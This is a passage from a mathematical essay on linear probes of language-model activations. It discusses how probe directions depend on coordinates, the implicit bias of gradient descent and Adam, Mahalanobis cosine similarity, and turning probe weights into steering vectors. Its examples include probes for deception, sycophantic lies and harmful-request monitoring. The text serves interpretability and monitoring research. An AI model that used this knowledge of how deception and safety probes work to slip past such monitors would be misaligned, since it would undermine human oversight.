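to the logarithm of the probability of the labels. X is the table of activations with one row per example and an extra column of ones, W is a diagonal matrix with p(1 − p) for each example, and det is the determinant. A change of coordinates multiplies the determinant by the square of det A. Its logarithm therefore changes by a constant that does not involve the weights, and the best probe stays the same. As Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, explain, this penalty has no strength to tune, and the fitted weights are finite even on separable data.

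The method requires X to have full rank, so there must be more examples than coordinates. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz meet this condition in their simulations. In one set they used 2,000 examples and up to 1,100 coordinates, and the fits took less than two minutes on average. They found that the weights are too small when the classes are separable, and they propose a single factor to correct the length. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates, the method would need more than 4,096 labeled examples.

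This requirement follows from a more general theorem in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*. If transforming all the inputs does not change a learning method's results, and the transformation leaves the training data unchanged, then the method must give an input and its transformed version the same score. The paper uses the theorem to show when neural networks cannot learn that two letters match, but it also applies to probes.

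Suppose there are fewer training examples than coordinates, and take any two new activations that are not weighted sums of the training activations. Some invertible matrix leaves every training activation unchanged and maps the first new activation to the second. A method that is invariant to all invertible matrices must then give both the same score. The method therefore gives practically every new input the same score, so its AUROC is one half.

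Tsatsos fitted probes on XSTest with far fewer prompts than coordinates, and the probes still worked on unseen types of prompt. A fully invariant method could not have done this from those activations alone. The default penalty uses the Euclidean inner product on standardized coordinates, which supplied the missing information about which directions were likely to matter.

A researcher can get around this limit by estimating the metric from more data. Estimating a covariance requires no labels, and every token of ordinary text provides an activation. If Σ_u is the covariance over a large body of unlabeled text, the penalty λ w·(Σ_u w) does not depend on the coordinates, as long as the researcher transforms the unlabeled activations along with the labeled ones. The ridge-regression direction is then (Σ + λΣ_u)^(-1)δ, which moves from Fisher's direction toward Σ_u^(-1)δ as λ grows. Unlike the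 penalty built from the training data, this one can add stability, because noise in the small labeled sample does not affect Σ_u. The method assumes that variation in general text is a good guide to the concept in question.

Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite an existing probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations while keeping its performance on the task. They describe the resulting probes as invariant to affine transformations (multiplication by a matrix plus a shift). Each coefficient belongs to an example text, so its meaning doesn't depend on the coordinate system. They also found that, in some cases, a probe trained on a base model does poorly on the fine-tuned version partly because fine-tuning has applied a simple transformation to parts of the activation space. A sum of activations still changes under A as a steering vector does, so scoring a new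 activation against it requires an inner product that changes with the coordinates, such as the one given by Σ^(-1).

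## Does dropping the penalty remove the dependence on coordinates?

Removing the L2 penalty makes a logistic probe independent of the coordinates only if the unpenalized loss has a single finite minimum. Probes on language models usually don't meet this condition, because researchers rarely have enough labeled examples for the classes to overlap. The loss then approaches zero as the weights grow along any of many directions. The training algorithm determines which of these directions the probe takes. The usual algorithms, gradient descent and Adam, both rely on a measure of the weights' length that depends on the coordinates.

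### How many examples make the classes overlap?

If the training activations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then the equations w·h = y, one for each example, have a solution for any labels, even random ones. Some probe therefore scores every positive example +1 and every negative example −1. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, use this argument to show that linearly independent data are always separable. Activations are typically linearly independent when there are no more examples than coordinates. Tsatsos had far fewer prompts than coordinates, so the training data for those probes were almost certainly separable.

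An unpenalized probe may have no finite optimum even when there are somewhat more examples than coordinates. Candès and Sur calculated a threshold for κ, the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples, when the activations are Gaussian and the labels follow a true logistic probe. As both numbers grow, the probability that a finite optimum exists tends to 1 if κ is below the threshold and to 0 if κ is above it. The threshold depends on the true probe's constant and on how much its score varies, but not on the covariance of the activations.

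When the true constant is zero, which makes the classes equally common, the threshold is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of the average of

(tV − Z)₊².

Here Z is a standard Gaussian variable, V is the standardized score of the true probe multiplied by the label, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, V is also a standard Gaussian. Then tV − Z is symmetric around zero with variance t² + 1, so replacing its negative values with zero halves its average square to (t² + 1)/2. This is smallest at t = 0, where it equals ½, so a finite optimum requires more than two examples per coordinate. Thomas Cover had already proved this condition for this case.

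The threshold falls as the labels depend more on the activations or as the classes become less balanced. It is 0.255, or nearly four examples per coordinate, when 90 percent of the labels are positive and the labels are independent of the activations. In simulations with 4,000 examples, Candès and Sur found a finite optimum in every run with κ below 0.24 and in none with κ above 0.28.

With 4,096 coordinates, an unpenalized probe needs more than 8,192 balanced examples to have a finite optimum, even if the labels are random. It needs more if the activations encode the property, and the number required per coordinate grows without limit as the signal gets stronger. The probes that work best are therefore the most likely to have no finite optimum. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so these figures are only a guide.

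### Gradient descent and the Euclidean margin

On separable data, gradient descent with small enough steps drives the loss to zero, and the weights grow without limit while it does so.

Each step of gradient descent replaces w with w − ηg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. For the logistic loss, g is minus the sum of y(1 − q)h over the examples, where q is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of activations, so it changes under A as a steering vector does, while w changes as probe weights do. Subtracting ηg from w is the same type mismatch as adding probe weights to an activation.

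The effect on training takes one line to work out. In the new coordinates the gradient is Ag, so the step is w' → w' − ηAg. Multiplying by Aᵀ converts this to the old coordinates:

w → w − ηAᵀAg = w − ηMg.

Gradient descent in the new coordinates is thus gradient descent in the old ones with every gradient multiplied by M. If M is the identity, as it is for a rotation, the path stays the same; otherwise it changes. When the classes overlap, both paths still end at the same minimum, because Mg is zero only where the gradient g is zero. When the classes are separable, the gradient is never zero, so the paths can go in different directions.

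Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a probe has no constant b, the direction of w converges under gradient descent to that of the maximum-margin separator. This holds for any starting point and any small enough step size. The maximum-margin separator is the shortest w with y(w·h) at least 1 for every training example. A probe's margin is its lowest value of y(w·h) over the training examples, divided by the length of w, and it equals the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

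An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score improves, so once the weights are large, only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, contribute noticeably. The weights then become a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients, the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

"Shortest" refers to Euclidean length. After a change of coordinates, gradient descent finds the w' with the smallest w'·w', which in the old coordinates is the w with the smallest w·(M^(-1)w). An L2 penalty applied after the change penalizes the same quantity. Soudry and colleagues also recount an earlier result that the penalized probe tends to the maximum-margin separator as λ goes to zero, so dropping the penalty leads to the same direction as shrinking it toward zero.

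The direction converges slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the error in the direction has fallen only as 1/log t. Halving that error means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that dividing each gradient by its length makes the error fall as log t/√t for the exponential loss, e^(−ys), which behaves like the logistic loss when scores are large.

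A common shortcut is to treat the constant b as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then minimizes w·w + b² rather than w·w. Adding the same vector to every activation changes the b that a given probe needs, so the final direction depends on the origin as well as the units.

Squared error has a similar problem. With fewer examples than coordinates, many probes fit the labels exactly. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues note in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) that gradient descent started from zero reaches the one of these probes with the smallest Euclidean length.

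### Steepest descent, Adam and other norms

Gunasekar and colleagues extended the margin result to other ways of measuring length. Steepest descent in a given norm chooses the step v that minimizes

g·v + ½‖v‖²,

which trades the expected fall in the loss against the size of the step. With the Euclidean norm, v is −g, so this is gradient descent. If the norm is the sum of the absolute values, only the weight with the largest gradient moves, an algorithm known as coordinate descent. If the norm is the largest absolute value (the max norm), all the weights move by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

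"Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry" proves that, with separable data, exponential loss and bounded step sizes, steepest descent reaches the maximum margin measured in its own norm from any starting point. AdaGrad gives each weight its own step size based on its past gradients, but its final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, also adjusts each weight separately. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the same amount, as in steepest descent with the max norm.

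Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam reaches the maximum margin in the max norm on separable data. Their proof assumes that each step uses all the training examples, that the learning rate decays to zero slowly enough for its sum to grow without limit, and that the average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as the average of gradients. It also omits the small constant ε that software adds to the denominator. If the learning rate decays as 1/√t, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), much faster than under gradient descent.

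Rotating the activations doesn't affect gradient descent, but it can change a probe trained with Adam, because a rotation changes the largest weight.

### A two-point example

Two training examples are enough to show the difference. Suppose the activation (1, 1) has a positive label and (−1, −1) a negative one. Both examples have yh = (1, 1), so any probe with w₁ + w₂ > 0 classifies them correctly, and scaling up w drives the loss to zero. The constant b stays at zero by symmetry.

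If the weights start at zero, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so gradient descent moves only along (1, 1). Adam does too, because it changes both weights by the same amount at each step.

If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, the positive example becomes (1, 10), so every gradient is a multiple of (1, 10) and gradient descent gives weights proportional to (1, 10). Converting them back to the original coordinates multiplies the second weight by 10, which gives (1, 100). Adam still takes equal steps in both coordinates and gives (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which converts to (1, 10).

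| Algorithm | Length it uses | Direction found in the original coordinates | Direction found after rescaling | The same direction, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | (1, 100) |
| Adam without ε | largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute weights | any mix of the two coordinates | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

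All these probes fit the training data perfectly, but they can classify new inputs differently. An activation of (3, −1) scores 2 with the weights (1, 1), −7 with (1, 10) and −97 with (1, 100), so the first probe classifies it as positive and the other two as negative. The training data does not determine which is right, because both examples lie on a single line.

Adam doesn't remove the dependence on coordinates, even though it adjusts each weight separately. To give the same probe in both coordinate systems, its steps for the second weight would have to be one tenth as large after the rescaling, but they stay the same size. Gradient descent is further off, since its steps become ten times as large.

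### When does Adam's result apply?

The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers learning rates that decay to zero, but researchers often train probes at a constant rate. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of Adam without ε, with learning rates proportional to t^α, where α = 0 gives a constant rate and negative α gives decay. The results depend on the model's degree of homogeneity, which is the number L for which multiplying all the model's parameters by z multiplies its score by z^L. L is 1 for a linear probe and equals the number of layers for a network without constant terms.

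For a linear probe, their results divide the schedules as follows:

- For α below 0, Adam maximizes the margin in the max norm, provided that the loss goes to zero, the margin stays positive and the direction of the weights settles down.
- For α from 0 to ½, which includes a constant rate, they prove the same result only if the direction of the gradient also settles down and none of its entries tends to zero relative to the others.
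- For α above ½, no single norm or other fixed measure of size describes where Adam ends up.

The extra condition in the middle range is demanding because, when it holds, Adam eventually moves every weight at the same rate, so all the final weights have the same magnitude. The two-point example meets this condition, but a probe with many support vectors generally won't. Whether Adam maximizes the max-norm margin at a constant rate without it is an open question.

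The negative result applies to a linear probe only if the learning rate grows faster than √t, which would be an unusual choice. For general L, it applies when α is above 1/L − ½, so at a constant learning rate it applies only to networks with three or more layers. For these networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam maximizes a weighted Euclidean margin whose weights depend on the course of training. Their experiments used three-layer networks that classified handwritten digits, so they provide little evidence about probes.

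Adam's constant ε, which is 10^(−8) by default in PyTorch, also affects the probe's direction. On separable data the gradients shrink toward zero, and once they are well below ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number. Its steps then resemble those of gradient descent, and the probe eventually turns toward the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. If the learning rate decays as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε). The time to get a given fraction of the way to the Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 10^(−4) to 10^(−8) roughly quadruples the first time but squares the second.

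They also trained classifiers on eight simulated datasets with 64 examples and 128 coordinates. At the smallest ε, 10^(−11), 83 percent of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained after the steps came to resemble those of gradient descent. The steps change this way when the training loss is about as small as ε, so a researcher who stops at a loss of 0.001 would never see it. The max norm therefore better describes practical probes trained on all the examples at once.

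The margin Adam reaches can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes Adam when each step uses a single example. The running average then contains the squares of individual gradients, which can be large even when the gradients nearly cancel in the sum. On datasets where every coordinate of an example has the same absolute value, the paper proves that this version reaches the Euclidean maximum margin. On general data, when the average of squared gradients has a very long memory, the analysis leads to a margin in a norm given by a matrix that depends on the data.

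Using this matrix doesn't remove the dependence on coordinates, so it doesn't avoid the choice of a metric. In the two-point example, both points give proportional gradients, so the batch size makes no difference, and Adam without ε still gives (1, 10) instead of (1, 1) after the rescaling.

### Early stopping

Researchers often stop training before the weights grow large, for example after a fixed number of steps or when accuracy on separate data stops improving. Wu and colleagues showed an advantage of this for separable training data from a source with noisy labels, where no probe could classify all new inputs correctly. They proved that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. If training never stops, the expected loss on new inputs grows without limit. The best stopping time in the proof depends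 on the true probe, so in practice researchers have to estimate it from validation data.

Early stopping acts much like an L2 penalty. For any smooth convex loss, Wu and colleagues found that the probe from t steps of gradient descent, starting at zero with step size η, is always within 45 degrees of the probe that minimizes the average loss plus w·w/(2ηt). With 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the matching λ is 0.005. A difference within 45 degrees can still matter. In the two-number example, a turn of 39 degrees lowered the AUROC by 0.06. On separable data, the angle goes to zero as training continues.

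Stopping gradient descent early makes the probe's direction depend on the coordinates. If the classes are equally common, the first step is proportional to the difference in means, δ, so a probe stopped after that step has the same direction as one trained with a very strong penalty. Further training turns the probe away from δ, but *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) notes that gradient descent converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The weight along a direction with little variance may therefore still be far from its final value when training stops.

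The two-number example has overlapping classes, so gradient descent on the average loss eventually reaches the same probe in any coordinates, (1, 10) in the original ones. With a step size of 1, the first step there gives the weights (0.25, 0.025). The second weight has to reach 10 and gains at most 0.025 per step, so this takes at least 400 steps. If the second coordinate is made ten times larger, the first step gives (0.25, 0.25), which has the direction of the best probe in the new coordinates. Stopping after ten steps therefore gives a poor direction in the original coordinates and the best one in the new coordinates, even though the data are not separable and there is no penalty.

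### Why some metric is unavoidable

Some algorithms do not need an outside measure of length. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Under a change of coordinates H becomes AHAᵀ, so the step becomes

(AHAᵀ)^(-1)Ag = A^(-T)H^(-1)g,

which is the rule for probe weights. Started from zero, Newton's method therefore follows the same path in every coordinate system. But H has an inverse only if there are at least as many examples as coordinates. Whitening the activations before gradient descent also removes the dependence, and it has a similar requirement.

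Kornblith and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. They studied similarity indexes, which measure how alike two networks' activations are on the same inputs. One reason to want an index that ignores every invertible change of coordinates is that the next layer of a network can undo any such change. But if there are at least as many coordinates as inputs and the activations are linearly independent, some invertible matrix maps the first network's activations exactly onto the second's. The index then has to give both networks the same score when it compares them with a third, even if random numbers replace one network's activations.

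The same limit applies to probes, since a fully invariant method cannot rank new inputs when there are fewer examples than coordinates. A probe trained without a penalty can rank them only because the training algorithm selects one of the many probes that separate the training examples.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity index should ignore only rotations and uniform rescaling. They observed that image classifiers trained from different random starting points had similar large principal components. The relative scale of different directions therefore seems to carry information, which an index that ignored every invertible linear transformation would discard. Their evidence comes mainly from image networks, so it does not show that Euclidean length is the best choice for a language model.

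They also show that a measure unaffected by both rotations and the units of individual coordinates must be unaffected by every invertible linear change of coordinates. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each coordinate, followed by another rotation or reflection. So with fewer examples than coordinates, a useful probe has to depend on the units or the choice of axes, unless the metric comes from additional data.

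## When do two probes count as pointing the same way?

Two probes for the same property can have different weights because of the penalty, the training algorithm or the examples. Researchers usually compare the weights using cosine similarity, which depends on the coordinates because it scales both weight vectors to unit Euclidean length.

In the two-number example, Fisher's probe (1, 10) and the difference in means (1, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.20. If we also use the difference in means as a probe and multiply the second coordinate of every input by 10, the weights must become (1, 1) and (1, 0.01) to give the same scores as before. Their cosine similarity is then 0.71.

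### Low cosines as evidence of separate directions

Recommender systems have the same problem. They learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Multiplying the first entry of every user vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every item vector by 10 changes the cosines between items but not the predictions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that one common training objective does not determine this scale. In a model with as many coordinates as items, one equally good solution makes the cosine between every two different items zero. Another common objective fixes the scale by penalizing the user and item vectors separately, but the resulting cosines are not guaranteed to measure similarity well.

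*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training. Bouhsine argues that keeping item vectors at unit length during training removes the free scale, whereas normalizing them afterwards is too late. This works if enough items point in varied directions, but can fail otherwise. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both keep length one if their first entries are multiplied by 1.41 and their second entries by 0.66, but their cosine changes from −0.28 to 0.44. Anyone who fits a probe to a finished language model can't use this remedy, because training has already set the scale of the activations.

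Probing studies nevertheless draw conclusions from low cosines. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained L2-penalized logistic probes on seven datasets of trivia, biology, mathematics and other questions to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Most pairs of probes in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct had a cosine below 0.5, and Azizian et al. concluded that the model represents truthfulness in largely orthogonal directions for different tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from three question sets and five models, where no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31.

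The cosines are the weakest part of Azizian and colleagues' case. The cosine between two probes had a correlation of only 0.59 with how well one worked on the other's task, so it accounted for about 35 percent of the variation. Two of their other findings don't involve angles. Most probes did much worse on other tasks than on their own, and no weighted sum of the probes from six tasks did as well on the seventh task as that task's own probe.

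A large angle between two directions can also make little difference to a probe's performance. Tsatsos compared models with successors trained from them and found that the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On XSTest, the old probe's AUROC on the new model changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. The angle was stable only in standardized coordinates. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor, the average cosine was 0.82 when both models' activations were divided by the base model's standard deviations. On raw activations, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were in the training set, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it.

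### Weighting the cosine by covariance

A comparison that doesn't depend on the coordinates needs an inner product that changes with them. For two probes u and v, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, is

u·(Σv) / √(u·(Σu) × v·(Σv)).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores over a dataset, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the scores. Directions in which the activations barely vary have almost no influence on it, even if the probes' weights on them are large.

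The usual choice of covariance is the one over both classes together, Σ_tot = Σ + ¼δδᵀ when the classes are equally common. In the example it has 1.25 and 0.0125 on the diagonal and 0.025 elsewhere. Multiplying it by Fisher's weights (1, 10) gives (1.5, 0.15), whose dot product with (1, 0.1) is 1.515. The two scores have variances of 3 and 1.255, so the Mahalanobis cosine is

1.515 / √(3 × 1.255) = 0.78.

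It is also 0.78 after the second coordinate is rescaled, because the scores are the same.

The better-known Mahalanobis distance between two activations uses Σ^(-1) instead of Σ. It measures a gap in standard deviations, so it has to divide by the variance. The rules for changing coordinates lead to the same conclusion. For activations, the quantity that keeps its value is the one with the inverse,

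(Ah)·((AΣAᵀ)^(-1)Ah) = h·(Σ^(-1)h),

while for probe weights it is w·(Σw), the variance of the score.

With the wrong matrix, the cosine between two probes again depends on the coordinate system. For Fisher's probe and a probe that reads only the first coordinate, (1, 0), the cosine under Σ_tot is 0.77 in both coordinate systems. Under the inverse of Σ_tot, it is −0.19 in the original coordinates and 0.63 in the rescaled ones.

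For directions that are differences between activations, the inverse covariance is the correct metric. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a whitened cosine that uses this metric, with a separate covariance for each layer estimated from 600 prompts. It adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance, which, like a ridge penalty, makes the metric Euclidean in any direction where the activations on those prompts don't vary.

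The Mahalanobis cosine depends on the dataset but not on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a dataset has two uncorrelated coordinates, and the first has a standard deviation of 1. If the second also has a standard deviation of 1, the probes (1, 10) and (1, 0.1) have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.20, the same as their Euclidean cosine. If the second has a standard deviation of 0.001, the Mahalanobis cosine rounds to 1.00. Two probes therefore don't have a single angle between them. Their scores can agree on one kind of text and disagree on another, which matters to someone who wants to reuse a probe.

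The covariance here comes from activations on a particular task, whereas the causal inner product, another alternative to Euclidean length, uses one matrix for the whole model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends data-based weighting from probes to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The method scales each head's weight matrix by how much the activations vary along each axis before comparing it with another head's.

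### How well does each cosine predict transfer?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested the Mahalanobis cosine on probes for truth and lying. The probes used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Five of the ten datasets contained true and false claims: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. One contained sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user, and another contained true and false statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. The other three came from earlier tests of deception, such as a simulated insider-trading scenario.

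They trained a logistic probe on each dataset and measured its AUROC on every other one. Probes trained on one kind of claim generally worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They also computed the cosine between each transferred probe and a probe trained on the target dataset. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine, which used the covariance of the target data, predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the Euclidean cosine. The Euclidean cosine was near zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred well (AUROC 0.99 from definitional to empirical claims) and pairs that didn't (0.60 from sycophantic lies to definitional claims).

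This weakens the argument that low cosines show separate truth directions. Poor transfer doesn't establish that they are separate either, since a single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues concluded that directions specific to one kind of truth coexist with general ones.

In a second paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) repeated the test on 24 datasets, three models and four layers of the largest model. They used one half of each target dataset to fit the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure the AUROC.

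| Model and datasets | R² with the Mahalanobis cosine | R² with the Euclidean cosine | R² with variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender of author or person described | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

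The last column uses a covariance matrix with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, which is the same as standardizing the activations and then taking the Euclidean cosine. This cosine did no better overall than the raw Euclidean cosine, so standardizing is not enough to make cosines between probes informative, because the correlations between coordinates also matter.

### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

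The second paper also explains the result. For any probe w, let

s = w·δ / √(w·(Σw)),

which is the gap between the two classes' average scores in units of the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. In the example, the difference-in-means probe has s = 1.01 and an AUROC of 0.76.

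The reference is Fisher's probe for the target data, f = Σ^(-1)δ. Its own value of s is z = √(δ·(Σ^(-1)δ)), the largest that any linear probe can reach. Since Σf = δ and Σ_tot = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, the three products in the Mahalanobis cosine simplify:

- w·(Σ_tot f) = (w·δ)(1 + z²/4)
- w·(Σ_tot w) = (w·(Σw))(1 + s²/4)
- f·(Σ_tot f) = z²(1 + z²/4)

Dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives

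(s/z) √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)].

In the example, z = 1.41, so the formula gives 0.714 × 1.093 = 0.78, as before. When z is very large, the formula approaches s/√(4 + s²), which depends on the target task only through s.

| s | Mahalanobis cosine (large z) | AUROC | Straight line 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
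| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Both the cosine and the AUROC rise steeply at first and then level off as s grows. Because they level off at similar rates, plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.564) at the center. The line bends only near the top, because the AUROC can't exceed 1.

The limit s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels, coded as +1 and −1. A reference probe with a very large z gives nearly the same score to every example in a class, so correlating another probe's scores with the reference scores is nearly the same as correlating them with the labels.

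This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. z was at least 22 on every target dataset and usually above 100, measured on the same half of the data that trained the reference. Each half had at most about 2,000 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, so a probe could fit it almost perfectly. On held-out examples the probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on their own tasks, which requires an s of only about 2.3. The Mahalanobis cosine was therefore close to a direct measurement of the transferred probe on one half of a dataset, and it predicted the result on the other half.

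As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, the method needs labeled target data. Anyone with such data can compute the AUROC directly, so the formula is more useful for interpreting similarity than for avoiding a test. It shows that two probes are similar, in the sense relevant to transfer, when their scores are correlated on the target data. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) studies a related approach that needs no target labels and estimates the accuracy of classifiers on new data from how often pairs of them agree.

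### Where the line breaks

Ying and colleagues tested four departures from their assumptions, the first two on the language-model data and the others on simulated data.

- **Within-class covariance.** If Σ replaces Σ_tot, the cosine becomes exactly s/z. It no longer levels off along with the AUROC, and R² falls from 0.98 to 0.83. This version still has a use, since s/z is the share of the best possible separation that a probe achieves. In the example the difference-in-means probe achieves 71 percent.
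- **A difference-in-means reference.** R² falls to 0.79. The derivation relies on Σf = δ, which turns the numerator into a multiple of w·δ. With δ as the reference, the numerator contains w·(Σδ), which s doesn't determine. The transferred probe can be of any kind, but the reference must be close to Fisher's.
- **Weakly separated classes.** For small z, each task has its own slope, and a single line through tasks with z between 0.1 and 2 had an R² of 0.67. A cosine of 1 then means only that a probe is as good as the best one available. At z = 0.5, that is an AUROC of 0.64.
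- **Class imbalance.** If a fraction π of the examples is positive, π(1 − π) replaces the ¼ in the formulas. The AUROC doesn't depend on π, but the cosine does. A probe with s = 2 has an AUROC of 0.92 in either case, while its cosine with a very good reference is 0.71 for balanced classes and 0.27 if 2 percent of examples are positive. Simulations with fractions from 0.5 down to 0.004 gave an R² of 0.84.

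Class imbalance matters most for monitoring, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. A researcher who estimates the covariance from real traffic can expect low cosines even for probes that rank requests well. Non-Gaussian scores seem to be a less serious problem, since the relationship stayed nearly linear in simulations with strongly non-Gaussian data.

### Similar scores and similar effects

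A high Mahalanobis cosine means that two probes give similar scores on a chosen dataset, but it doesn't mean that the model uses either direction. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether a statement is true and affects the model's output, and another is a copy that no later layer uses. Probes on the two coordinates have a Mahalanobis cosine of 1, but only changing the first can change the output.

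*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Ying and colleagues extracted general truth directions from all the kinds of data together and then, after removing these, directions specific to each kind. In Llama-3.3-70B, the first general direction classified statements with an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00 on every kind. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with directions found in the same way and measured its preference for correct over incorrect answers on 1,024 factual questions. This preference, a difference in log-probability, rose by 0.05 on average with the specific directions and fell by 0.07 with the general one. These effects are small, and the questions resemble the data used to find some of the specific directions, but steering with the direction that predicted truth most broadly still did not strengthen the model's preference for correct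 answers.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) similarly found that logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the best detectors of deception and awareness of high stakes on new kinds of data, but the difference in means had the larger effect when added to the activations.

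## Can a probe's weights be used directly to edit activations?

To change a property of a model's activations, researchers often take a probe that detects it and add the probe's weights to the activations. For example, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trains logistic probes to tell pairs of emotions apart in Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, scales each weight vector to length one and uses the results as steering vectors at several layers. Steering with RAPTOR, the tuned ridge probe, works the same way.

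Adding a probe's weights w to an activation raises the probe's score, because w·w is positive. Adding any vector v for which w·v is positive also raises it, and half of all vectors meet that condition. Choosing w from that half relies on the Euclidean inner product, and a different inner product generally leads to a different vector.

### What the weights leave open

Yao and colleagues showed that no rule can turn a probe's weights into a steering vector without some additional structure. Call the rule F. If it gave the same edit in every coordinate system, it would have to satisfy

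F(A^(-T)w) = A F(w)

for every invertible matrix A, since weights change to A^(-T)w and steering vectors to Av. When activations have two or more coordinates, the only rule with this property gives the zero vector for every probe.

No rule that uses only a probe's weights can give a nonzero steering vector that is the same in every coordinate system. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), so its score is the first coordinate, x, and the rule returns the steering vector (p, q). If we replace the second coordinate, y, with y + 3x, the score is still x and the weights are still (1, 0), so the rule must return (p, q) again. But this change turns the original steering vector into (p, q + 3p), which equals (p, q) only if p = 0. Doubling the second coordinate also leaves the weights unchanged, but it turns (0, q) into (0, 2q), so q must be 0 too. The same argument applies to every nonzero probe, because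 each has weights (1, 0) in some coordinate system.

In the two-number example, adding the weights (1, 10) in the original coordinates raises the probe's score by 101. In the rescaled coordinates, the same probe has weights (1, 1), and adding them raises the score by 2. The second edit is the same as adding (1, 0.1) in the original coordinates, so the two edits differ in direction as well as size.

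An inner product provides the missing link. The matrix M turns a steering vector v into an object of the probe kind, Mv, and its inverse turns weights into a steering vector, M^(-1)w. If the researcher converts M along with everything else, so that every vector keeps its length, M becomes A^(-T)MA^(-1). The new steering vector is then

(A^(-T)MA^(-1))^(-1)A^(-T)w = A M^(-1)w,

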